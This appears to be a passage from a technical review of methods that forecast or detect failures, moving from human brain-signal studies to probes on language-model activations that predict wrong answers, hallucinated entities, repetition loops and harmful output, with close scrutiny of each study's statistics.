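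Twenty-one students watched coloured dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen while an MEG system recorded their brain activity. Dots normally turned away from the object at a fixed point, about 1.2 seconds after they appeared. If a dot in the relevant colour went straight on, it was a target, and the participant had about 0.4 seconds to press a button before it hit the object. Half of the relevant dots were targets in the "active" blocks, but only 2 out of 32 were in the "monitoring" blocks. The miss rate fell at first and then stayed at about 17% in the active blocks, but rose to 76% by the last monitoring block.

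The method relies on the idea that someone who is about to miss a dot is not keeping track of its position properly. It has four steps:

1. The researchers divided each dot's approach into 15 distances, each lasting about 80 milliseconds. For every pair of distances, they trained a linear classifier, or decoder, to tell from the MEG signals which of the two the dot was at. This gave 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 decoders per person, trained on about 80% of that person's correct trials.
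2. For a new dot, each decoder is either right or wrong about the distance. At the farthest distance, 14 decoders give an answer. At the next, 13 more join them, and by the time the dot reaches the turning point all 105 have answered. The share of right answers so far is called the accumulated accuracy.
3. Some correct trials that played no part in the training show which accumulated accuracy is normal for that person. With A for the new dot's accumulated accuracy, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation on these correct trials, the method predicts a miss if A < μ − cσ.
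4. Choosing the constant c requires examples of misses. To avoid tuning c to the person they were testing, the researchers took the average of the values that worked best for the other 20 participants, which was about 0.4.

The paper gives the examples of a missed dot for which the decoders were right only 43% of the time and a correct trial for which they were right 67% of the time. Most cases are much less clear. On average, the decoders were right about 60% of the time on correct trials and 56% on misses, and the two distributions overlapped considerably.

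The method predicted misses with 59% accuracy only 80 milliseconds after a dot appeared, 1,160 milliseconds before the dot reached the turning point. Accuracy rose to about 64% with 800 milliseconds left and peaked at 65.4%, so waiting longer added very little. The brain has hardly begun to process a dot after 80 milliseconds, so the earliest forecasts may partly reflect the person's state before the dot appeared, as Ora and colleagues suggested for their own early signal.

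Accuracy did not differ clearly between the first and last blocks, so general fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Eye movements are harder to exclude, because looking away or blinking could both disturb the decoders and cause a miss. The decoding results were similar after the researchers removed eye-related signals from the recordings, but they acknowledge that such corrections are imperfect. A very similar loss of information about the dot's position also occurred when participants pressed the button at the wrong time or for the wrong dot, so the loss was not specific to misses.

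The method transfers only partly between people. The threshold constant came from other participants, but the decoders and the normal range came from each person's own recordings, so a new user would first have to supply hundreds of correct trials. In an earlier experiment, connections between sensory regions and regions involved in vigilance weakened before people missed sounds. The researchers found no such change before missed dots when they used a related measure of how similarly the front and back of the brain represented the dot's distance.

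### How many of these alarms would be true

The method's accuracy was 65.4% on a test where guessing gives 50%. People actually missed only 3% of the dots, an average of 58 out of 1,920 each. How many alarms would be true depends on the detection and false-alarm rates, which a single accuracy figure does not give separately. The threshold suggests that the method classified misses and correct trials about equally well. It is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean score of correct trials, and those scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about 34% of correct trials would trigger a false alarm. The other 66% would be classified correctly, which is close to the overall accuracy.

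With a detection rate of 65.4% and a false-alarm rate of 34.6%, the formula for the share of true alarms gives

(0.654 × 0.03) / (0.654 × 0.03 + 0.346 × 0.97) ≈ 0.06.

Over the whole experiment, the monitor would raise about 38 true alarms and 644 false ones for each person. People would be less than twice as likely to miss a dot that triggered an alarm as to miss an average dot.

This calculation includes dots that participants could never have missed. Half of the dots had the irrelevant colour, and a monitor could simply ignore them. Of the 960 relevant dots, only 270 were targets. The result depends strongly on which dots one counts:

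| Dots monitored | Number of dots | Base rate of misses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dots | 1,920 | 3% | 6% |
| Relevant colour only | 960 | 6% | 11% |
| Targets only | 270 | 21% | 34% |

A real forecast could not achieve the result in the last row, because nobody can tell that a dot is a target until it fails to turn. The second row is therefore the fairest estimate for this experiment. Work such as railway control resembles the monitoring blocks, where only one relevant dot in 16 was a target. Even if an operator missed every target, only about 11% of the alarms would be true.

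Some of the false alarms might have correctly detected a lapse of attention, even though no error followed. A person may have been inattentive when a harmless dot went by, and would have missed it if it had been a target. The experiment cannot show how common these cases are, because participants did not have to do anything when a dot turned away by itself.

### Recognising an error after it happens

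Errors are generally easier to recognise once they have happened. In *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System*, Kumar, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted to use the brain's response to failure to decide when a robot should help a patient move. They tested the idea on 12 healthy people and analysed data from 11. On each of 48 trials, the participant tried to raise and lower both arms before a screen announced "Time's up!". The researchers determined in advance which trials would fail by secretly varying the time allowed. Two to four seconds was too short for the exercise, and 15 seconds was plenty.

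A classifier using the half-second after the screen appeared distinguished failures from successes with 82% accuracy on single trials and an AUROC of 0.82. Comparing this accuracy with the 65.4% for missed dots requires accounting for guessing, because always guessing "success" would have been right 60.4% of the time. The classifier improved on guessing by 22 percentage points, compared with 15 for the missed dots.

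The tasks also differ in ways that probably favoured the rehabilitation study. Its participants learned of their failure from a screen and a beep, and the negative wave peaked 208 milliseconds later. The classic ERN does not depend on such feedback. Vidal and colleagues assign both responses to the same family of error signals, which probably share some sources in the brain. Participants were also still moving when the screen interrupted a failed trial, whereas their arms were at rest when a successful one ended. Kumar and colleagues removed muscle signals from the recordings, but traces of movement may still have helped the classifier.

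The 82%, like the forecasts for the moving dots, also depends on knowing exactly when to look. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the classifier could find the response to failure in a continuous recording without information about when the screen appeared. For each failure, they searched from two seconds before the screen to 0.7 seconds after it. The classifier detected 32% of the failures within 200 milliseconds, missed 64%, and registered a detection at the wrong time in the remaining 4%. If all the mistimed detections came in the two seconds before the screen, the system would raise nearly 70 false alarms an hour when run continuously.

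## Predictions made before the model writes anything

Some of the earliest signals in the human experiments seemed to reflect the person's state before the stimulus appeared. A language model has no comparable state because its activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so the earliest possible forecast comes after the model has read the question and before it writes its first token. A forecast made then precedes any mistake, which leaves time to send the question elsewhere. But every run on the same question starts from the same activations and gets the same score, so the forecast can at most estimate how often the model fails on that question.

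### How to build the forecast

The procedure has changed little between studies. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), it went as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers. The researchers used 60,000 trivia questions from a public set called TriviaQA, and five smaller sets on other subjects.
2. Give each question to the model and save the activation at the last token of the prompt, the first position that can reflect the whole question.
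3. Let the model answer. The researchers always took the most probable token, so each question had exactly one answer.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong against the reference answer.
5. Choose a layer and fit the probe. The best layer usually lay between the middle and the end of the stack.
6. Test the probe on new questions, both from the same set and from other sets.

The probe in this study was even simpler than a logistic regression. With μ₁ for the average activation before right answers and μ₀ for the average before wrong ones,

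w = μ₁ − μ₀ and score = (h − m)·w / |w|,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. The score measures how far an activation lies towards the "right answer" side. About 160 questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540 available for training.

Three years earlier, Anthropic researchers had tried a version that required more computation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict the share that would be correct. They adjusted the whole model, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Adding arithmetic, Python programming and a word-guessing task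 to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75. The predicted probabilities were often badly off on new tasks, usually too low.

The forecast also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

### A direction learned from trivia

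Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, a percentage that the model gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The other was a question-only baseline, a classifier that received a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The probe and the baseline both learned from trivia alone. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

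| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On trivia, a stronger question-only baseline built from decision trees beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 against 0.73 to 0.83. On other factual subjects, the probe beat both alternatives in nearly every case. The text classifiers probably learned which trivia topics a model handles well, which helps little with questions about when people were born. Stated confidence was close to chance for several of the smaller models, but it was the best predictor for Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic.

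The trivia direction failed on GSM8K for every model, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The activations still contained some relevant information. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, its accuracy rose from about 50% to between 65% and 67%. The trivia direction therefore seems to capture a different pattern from the one that matters for math word problems.

The threshold often failed to transfer to a new kind of question, even where the ranking of questions did. For the model Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy with the threshold from trivia was 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. A probe used on a new kind of question will probably need some marked answers of that kind to reset its threshold.

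Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Scores along the direction were lower for those questions than for questions the models answered incorrectly. The researchers therefore suggest that the direction can also be read as a measure of confidence.

### Success on mathematics and code

Probes trained on mathematics do considerably better on mathematics problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each model and benchmark in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the probes reached AUROCs of around 0.85 for several models, compared with about 0.77 for a classifier based only on which words the problem contained.

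The probe's advantage over the word-based classifier is smaller for code. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier scored 0.86. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program would be correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40% passed. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.88 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

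Longer task descriptions tend to go with harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66. Di Cicco therefore used a linear fit to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. The AUROC fell only to 0.84. This rules out length as the main explanation, but length is a weak baseline, as the result for word-based classifiers shows. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well a task's difficulty rating alone would predict success. Separate tests are needed to determine whether such probes measure anything beyond difficulty.

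### Difficulty for people and for models

A problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for people and for a model on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, whose results provide a difficulty rating for each problem. They trained one set of probes to predict this rating and another to predict how often the model succeeded. They scored both sets of predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order.

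The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Measurement noise probably explains some of this gap. The human ratings come from large numbers of students, whereas the researchers estimated the success rate of the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from five attempts per problem. Even with 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models, however, the correlation was only 0.64.

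Despite the lower correlation, the probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did. The correlation between the model's predicted difficulty and human difficulty also fell as the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 on its low reasoning setting to 0.45 on its high one. The model still wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign that it is about to fail.

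### Longer reasoning and weaker forecasts

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that forecasts get worse as models reason more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.78 on the low setting to 0.64 on the high one. The results for each benchmark, and for the AMC problems, which were not part of that average, show a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
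|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a harder competition. On the high setting, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC of 0.38 is based on only two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The AMC results are better evidence for a decline because the test is large, but there was no decline on MATH, and the AUROC on LiveCodeBench fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

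It would make sense for forecasts to be somewhat less accurate for longer responses, because a longer response involves more random choices after the forecast and gives the model more opportunities to correct an early mistake. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues predicted whether a chain of reasoning would succeed. Their forecasts were good before the first token, and using activations from later steps did not always improve them.

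### Refusals, format failures and a probe that can abstain

The same method can predict other properties of a response. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to forecast whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse a request, break a required format or give an answer with low confidence. These labels are easy to collect because a program can usually assign them from the output without the right answer for comparison.

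Each of their probes assigns a probability to each possible behaviour and makes a prediction only if the highest probability reaches a threshold, q. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. The threshold is based on conformal prediction, a family of methods for controlling how often a classifier is wrong. Using a separate validation set, the researchers choose the lowest q for which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are correct, counting only cases where its highest probability is at least q. If no threshold achieves 90%, the probe makes no predictions.

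Suppose the probe's highest probability is at least 0.8 in 300 of 1,000 validation cases, and the probe is right on 270 of those 300, or 90%. A threshold of 0.8 then meets the target, and the probe would make a prediction for about 30% of new prompts.

How often the probes made a prediction depended heavily on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of prompts with a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Over 83% |
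| Declining unanswerable questions | Over 15% and 44% on two datasets |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Answering with low confidence | Typically about 4% |

Predictions about whether the model would refuse were right more than 90% of the time. For JSON, a common data format, accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

The standard conformal guarantee does not cover this rule, although Ashok and May describe the accuracy as provably guaranteed. Standard conformal prediction produces a set of labels that includes the true one in at least 90% of all cases, provided that new cases resemble the validation set. An empty set, which amounts to abstaining, counts as a miss, so a method with this guarantee could abstain on at most 10% of cases, far less often than these probes do.

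Since accuracy also counts predictions that everything will go normally, these figures don't show what share of the failures the probes caught.

The probes were close to chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot recognise an error if the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognise it. The format may also partly explain the difference from the trivia results, since a model can guess the right option by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

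### Choosing a model by its predicted success

The most developed use of these forecasts is routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues had a probe for each candidate model and picked the model with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is its predicted chance of success, c is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. If a small model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and a large one has p = 0.92 and c = 1, the large model wins at λ = 0.1 (0.82 against 0.79) and the small one at λ = 0.2 (0.78 against 0.72).

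The researchers routed MATH problems among five options, including the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Each option answered a problem five times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High setting for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Medium setting for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
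| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The study's main result is that the router matched the high setting at about 70% lower cost. But using the medium setting for everything saves 71% and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The router at λ = 0.2 was 12% cheaper and 0.3 points more accurate than that simple policy. The last row shows that better forecasts would bring much larger gains.

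A router can predict the success of models whose activations it cannot access. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) used an open model's activations as it read each question to predict whether other models would succeed, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Its AUROC averaged 0.86 across 11 large models, compared with 0.80 for the best method based on the question's text. An open model's activations sometimes predicted another model's success better than that model's own activations did, which suggests that much of the signal concerns the question. Reading the question with the extra model added less than 1% to the cost, and at best the router cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model.

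The cost of a model's answer is also hard to know in advance, because output length varies widely. Milios and Pal (2026) report in *Scout Before You Route* that on LiveCodeBench, a model can write 11 to 121 times as much for one problem as for another, depending on the model. They added probes that forecast the length of each model's output from the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model. At equal accuracy, this cut costs by 9% to 33% on eight of nine benchmarks, compared with a router that assumed a typical length for each model. Knowing the lengths perfectly would have cut costs by 29% to 61%. On the ninth benchmark, whose solutions are short and similar, the forecasts saved almost nothing.

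### Spending more computation or asking a person

The forecast can also determine how much work one model does, as when it is used to choose between the settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Ashok and May used a probe to skip reasoning when it could predict the model's eventual answer with high confidence. The system then returned that answer immediately. On 27 text classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In *IntroLM* (2026), a small model estimates how likely it is to answer correctly while it processes the prompt. If the estimate is high enough, the small model answers, reusing the computation it has already done. Otherwise, a larger model answers.

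Sam and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, found that a model's replies to follow-up questions can predict its performance better than linear probes on activations. This method requires further queries to the model, whereas a probe needs only one reading of the prompt, so it suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed.

Developers can also use the forecast to refer a question to a person when the predicted chance of success is low, before anyone sees a wrong answer. In Di Cicco's experiment, 60% of first attempts failed, so even with a rough forecast, most of the programs referred would need attention. Where failures are rare, most referrals based on a rough forecast would be false alarms.

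## Warnings raised while the model is writing

A forecast made before the first token is the same for every run on a question. Once the model starts writing, runs diverge, and a monitor can compute a new score at every token. It may detect that a run is going wrong and stop it partway through. An AUROC over whole responses doesn't measure timing, so evaluators have to check separately whether the alarm comes before the mistake.

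### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented details in long answers while a model writes them. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which can be looked up. They made the labels in three steps:

1. They asked each model thousands of questions that call for detailed factual answers, for example about medical topics, court cases or famous people.
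2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, picked out the entities in each answer and looked for evidence. An entity counted as invented if the evidence contradicted it or if Claude could not verify it.
3. Every token of an entity received that entity's label.

The labels contain a fair number of mistakes, which limits how well any probe can score. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 factual errors into reworded Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities it checked.

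Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last token, "02", so there is little reason to require a high score on "born". The penalty therefore depends on every token's score at the start of training, then gradually shifts to depend on only the highest score within each entity.

The researchers trained linear probes and also adapted probes, which add small sets of trainable weights, called low-rank adapters, to the model's layers below the probe. They compared both with measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

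| Test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trivia results probably overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The medical results are more impressive, since the probes were not trained on any answers from that set.

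At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in long factual answers, and the adapted probe caught 72%. The false-alarm rate is per entity, so an answer with 20 correct entities would contain two false alarms on average.

These probes raise the alarm at the invented detail rather than before it. The evaluation uses the highest score among the entity's own tokens and ignores earlier ones, and the first part of training treats a high score outside an entity as an error. A probe could still fire on "born", a few tokens before the wrong year, but training steers it towards the most informative token, which here is the wrong year itself. A token's activation also exists only after the software has picked that token and run the model on it. The probes are therefore a form of failure detection, though the software could still keep the invented detail from the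 reader by holding back each token until the probe has checked it.

Obeso and colleagues tested a simple intervention of this kind on short factual questions. Without a monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the monitor, the system stopped and replied "I don't know" whenever any token's score exceeded a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

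### Detecting the onset with the least delay

If an alarm comes after the onset, its value depends on how soon after. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this delay with methods from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics also used in industrial quality control. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed:

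S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log(p₁(x) / p₀(x))).

Here x stands for the measurements at token t, p₁(x) is how likely they are if the model is hallucinating, and p₀(x) is how likely they are if it is not. The logarithm is positive when the measurements are more likely under hallucination than under normal text, and negative when they are less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

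Suppose the threshold is 4 and six successive tokens contribute −0.8, −0.5, 1.6, 1.1, −0.4 and 2.0. The total, which is never allowed to fall below 0, is then 0, 0, 1.6, 2.7, 2.3 and 4.3. The alarm comes at the sixth token because several moderately suspicious tokens together passed the threshold, though none reached it alone. Without the floor at 0, a long stretch of normal text would build up a negative total that later evidence would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm.

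Any such monitor takes at least about ln γ / D tokens to detect a hallucination, where D is the average evidence from a hallucinated token and the monitor may raise one false alarm per γ normal tokens. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for one set of measurements. If one false alarm is allowed per 100 normal tokens, the minimum delay is about ln 100 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

Itkin tested real detectors on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked the words that a model made up. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, taken from the text and the model's token probabilities. They did not read activations, so the experiment tests the timing method and not probes. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the results were:

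| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees on each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations, so the delays alone are misleading. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The marked hallucinations last only about 11 tokens on average, so even those that are caught have often ended by the time the detector raises an alarm.

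The false-alarm rate in this test is also very high for practical use. An average response contains about 120 tokens, so a monitor with one false alarm per 100 tokens would raise more than one false alarm per clean response on average. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens, and the detectors would then miss even more mistakes.

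The fastest detector raised its warning 19 tokens sooner than logistic regression. About 13 of those tokens came from scoring each token better, and only 4.5 came from using CUSUM to add up the scores. The learned scores captured less than a quarter of the evidence that Itkin estimated was in the measurements. He suggests that activations might separate hallucinated from normal text more clearly, but he did not test this.

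De Negri and colleagues point out that Itkin's evaluation counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, so it gives no credit for an early warning.

### How PREWARN tests for early warning

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation) to measure whether alarms come before a failure. It requires a marked onset for each failure and a limit on errors chosen in advance. In their experiments, the limit is a false-alarm budget, the share of healthy responses in which the monitor may raise an alarm. The protocol has three steps:

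1. On a validation set, find the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 5% of healthy responses contain an alarm.
2. Run the monitor with this threshold on new responses and record every token that it flags.
3. Compare the flagged tokens with the onset.

The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures in which the first alarm comes before the onset. The protocol also includes the median time between the first alarm and the onset, and the share of flagged tokens among the last 256 before the onset.

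The researchers applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches a length limit. Three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each gave ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, mostly about mathematics, code, medicine and following instructions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The loops occurred naturally, and the researchers did not change their frequency.

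They compared the probes with random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability, chosen to use up the same false-alarm budget. Random alarms come before the onset more often when loops start late, because more of the response then lies before the loop. At a budget of 5%, the results for linear probes on the unmodified model (frozen probes) were:

| Model | Loops tested | Warned before the onset | Random alarms before the onset | Median first alarm |
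|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only loops in which an alarm occurred. The probes flagged nearly all loops, whereas random alarms flagged about a third, so the comparison understates the probes' advantage. Random alarms gave an early warning in 8% of all loops for Apertus, 10% for Llama and 6% for Mistral.

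The probes gave real early warnings of most loops on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they were useful mainly for detecting loops that had already started. They flagged no larger a share of the 256 tokens before a Mistral loop than of earlier text, which suggests that the activations contain little sign of the loop until it starts. The frozen probes also warned less often on prompts from sources left out of training.

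### How many early warnings are right

A 5% limit on false alarms still allows many of them, because loops are rare. At the test set's loop rate of 3.2%, 10,000 Apertus responses would include 320 loops, and the probe would warn of about 211 before they began. At its test-set false-alarm rate of 5.6%, it would also raise about 542 false alarms. Only 28% of the alarms raised before a loop appears in the text would be right. The same calculation gives 48% for Llama and 32% for Mistral.

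A stricter budget reduces the false alarms but delays the true ones. The table gives the early-warning rate and the median time of the first alarm for the frozen probes:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43%, 38 tokens after | 18%, 250 tokens after | 8%, 300 tokens after |
| 5% | 66%, 172 tokens before | 59%, 137 tokens before | 26%, 108 tokens after |
| 10% | 75%, 253 tokens before | 72%, 368 tokens before | 38%, 57 tokens after |

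With a 1% budget, the median alarm comes after the onset in all three models. For Apertus, about half of the alarms raised before any loop is visible would be right, but the probe would warn of fewer than half of the loops. Whether probes give early warning of most loops therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

De Negri and colleagues cite an earlier loop detector that combined probe scores with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule. Duan and colleagues (2026) reported that it detected 64% to 76% of loops early, with leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. These long leads are hard to compare with those in the table because the detector's false-alarm rate was 24% to 34% and half of the test cases were loops.

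### A perfect AUROC without a single warning

De Negri and colleagues also tested a rule that gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the length limit and 0 to every other token. Their definition requires a loop to continue to the limit, and nearly all healthy responses end earlier, so the rule's AUROC was about 0.999 for all three models, higher than the frozen probe's for Llama and Mistral. But the rule gives no early warning, because it flags a loop only at token 4,096, typically about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

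The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it uses only the highest token score in each response, wherever that token is. To show this, the researchers altered the scores of three Apertus probes in two ways. In the first version, they shuffled the scores within each response, which moved many high scores from the loop to the text before it. In the second, they kept only the highest score in each response and set all others to the minimum. Both versions had the same AUROC as the original probe, but with a 1% budget, the first gave early warnings for 95% to 96% of loops and the second for 1% to 2%.

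Researchers who choose a probe by its AUROC may pick one that warns poorly. On Apertus, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset as the probe at the worst layer. Among 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by the share of these tokens flagged.

Simple formulas that counted repeated words or measured the model's confidence also had high AUROCs in most cases, but their alarms came before the onset little more often than random alarms did, and sometimes less often. This is to be expected, because text does not repeat until the first cycle of the loop is complete, and the model becomes unusually confident only once it can copy the previous cycle.

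### Adapted probes and the length of the response

As in the work on hallucinations, adapters made the probes more sensitive. Here the monitored model itself had to stay unchanged, so an adapted probe needs a second pass through the layers that contain the adapters. At the same layer and a 5% budget, the effect was:

| Model | Last 256 tokens flagged, frozen | Last 256 tokens flagged, adapted | Early warning, frozen | Early warning, adapted |
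|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 19% | 52% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama | 9% | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| Mistral | 3% | 15% | 26% | 31% |

The adapted probes flagged far more tokens before the onset, but mostly in responses where the frozen probe had already given a warning. For a monitor that stops the model at the first alarm, the gain is small and may not justify the extra computation.

Many of the added flags came more than a thousand tokens before the loop. On Apertus, they were more common that far ahead than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the probe may have picked up signs of the loop long before it began.

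The result is less certain for Llama. All the probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses as the responses got longer, and on Llama, they flagged tokens in long healthy responses as often as in responses that later looped. In both Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could forecast many loops just by estimating how long the response has run.

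The results for Mistral fit this concern. The delay of the length-limit rule implies that half of the loops started before about token 820 in Apertus, 1,140 in Llama and 410 in Mistral. The probes gave early warning of most loops only in the two models whose loops start late. This could also have a harmless explanation, since a late onset leaves more time for any warning signs to develop. A useful test would compare the probes with a rule that raises an alarm at a fixed length, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses reach it. The baselines did not include such a rule. If it warned as often as the probes, there would be little reason to read the activations.

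### Stopping harmful content partway through

If a safety filter checks only the complete answer, either the user has to wait for it or any harmful text appears before the filter can remove it. Several teams have therefore built streaming monitors, which check the text as it is written. The two below are separate language models that read the request and the answer, so they don't need access to the monitored model's activations.

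Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained such a monitor on about 29,000 responses. They had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the content words in those sentences, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful. The monitor scores every token and stops the response after flagging k tokens. Raising k within the range 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses that were stopped from about 99% to 91%.

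The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the harm had already begun by then, but their data suggest that it often had. Harmful responses averaged about 416 words. A third of those words were labelled harmful, and they were spread roughly evenly through the text, so the first 18% of a typical response would contain about 75 words, about 25 of them harmful.

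A monitor that reads the request also has a lot of information before the response starts. In the same data, 99% of harmful responses came from harmful requests, so a rule that stopped every response to a harmful request would catch nearly all the harmful responses, and 68% of the responses it stopped would be harmful. The monitor is clearly more precise than this rule, but stopping early is less impressive when the request is already a strong predictor of harm.

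Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained their monitor, StreamGuard, explicitly to forecast harm. For a partial answer, they had four language models write four continuations each. A safety classifier then scored all 16 completed answers, and the training target was the average:

risk(partial answer) = (harm₁ + harm₂ + … + harm₁₆) / 16.

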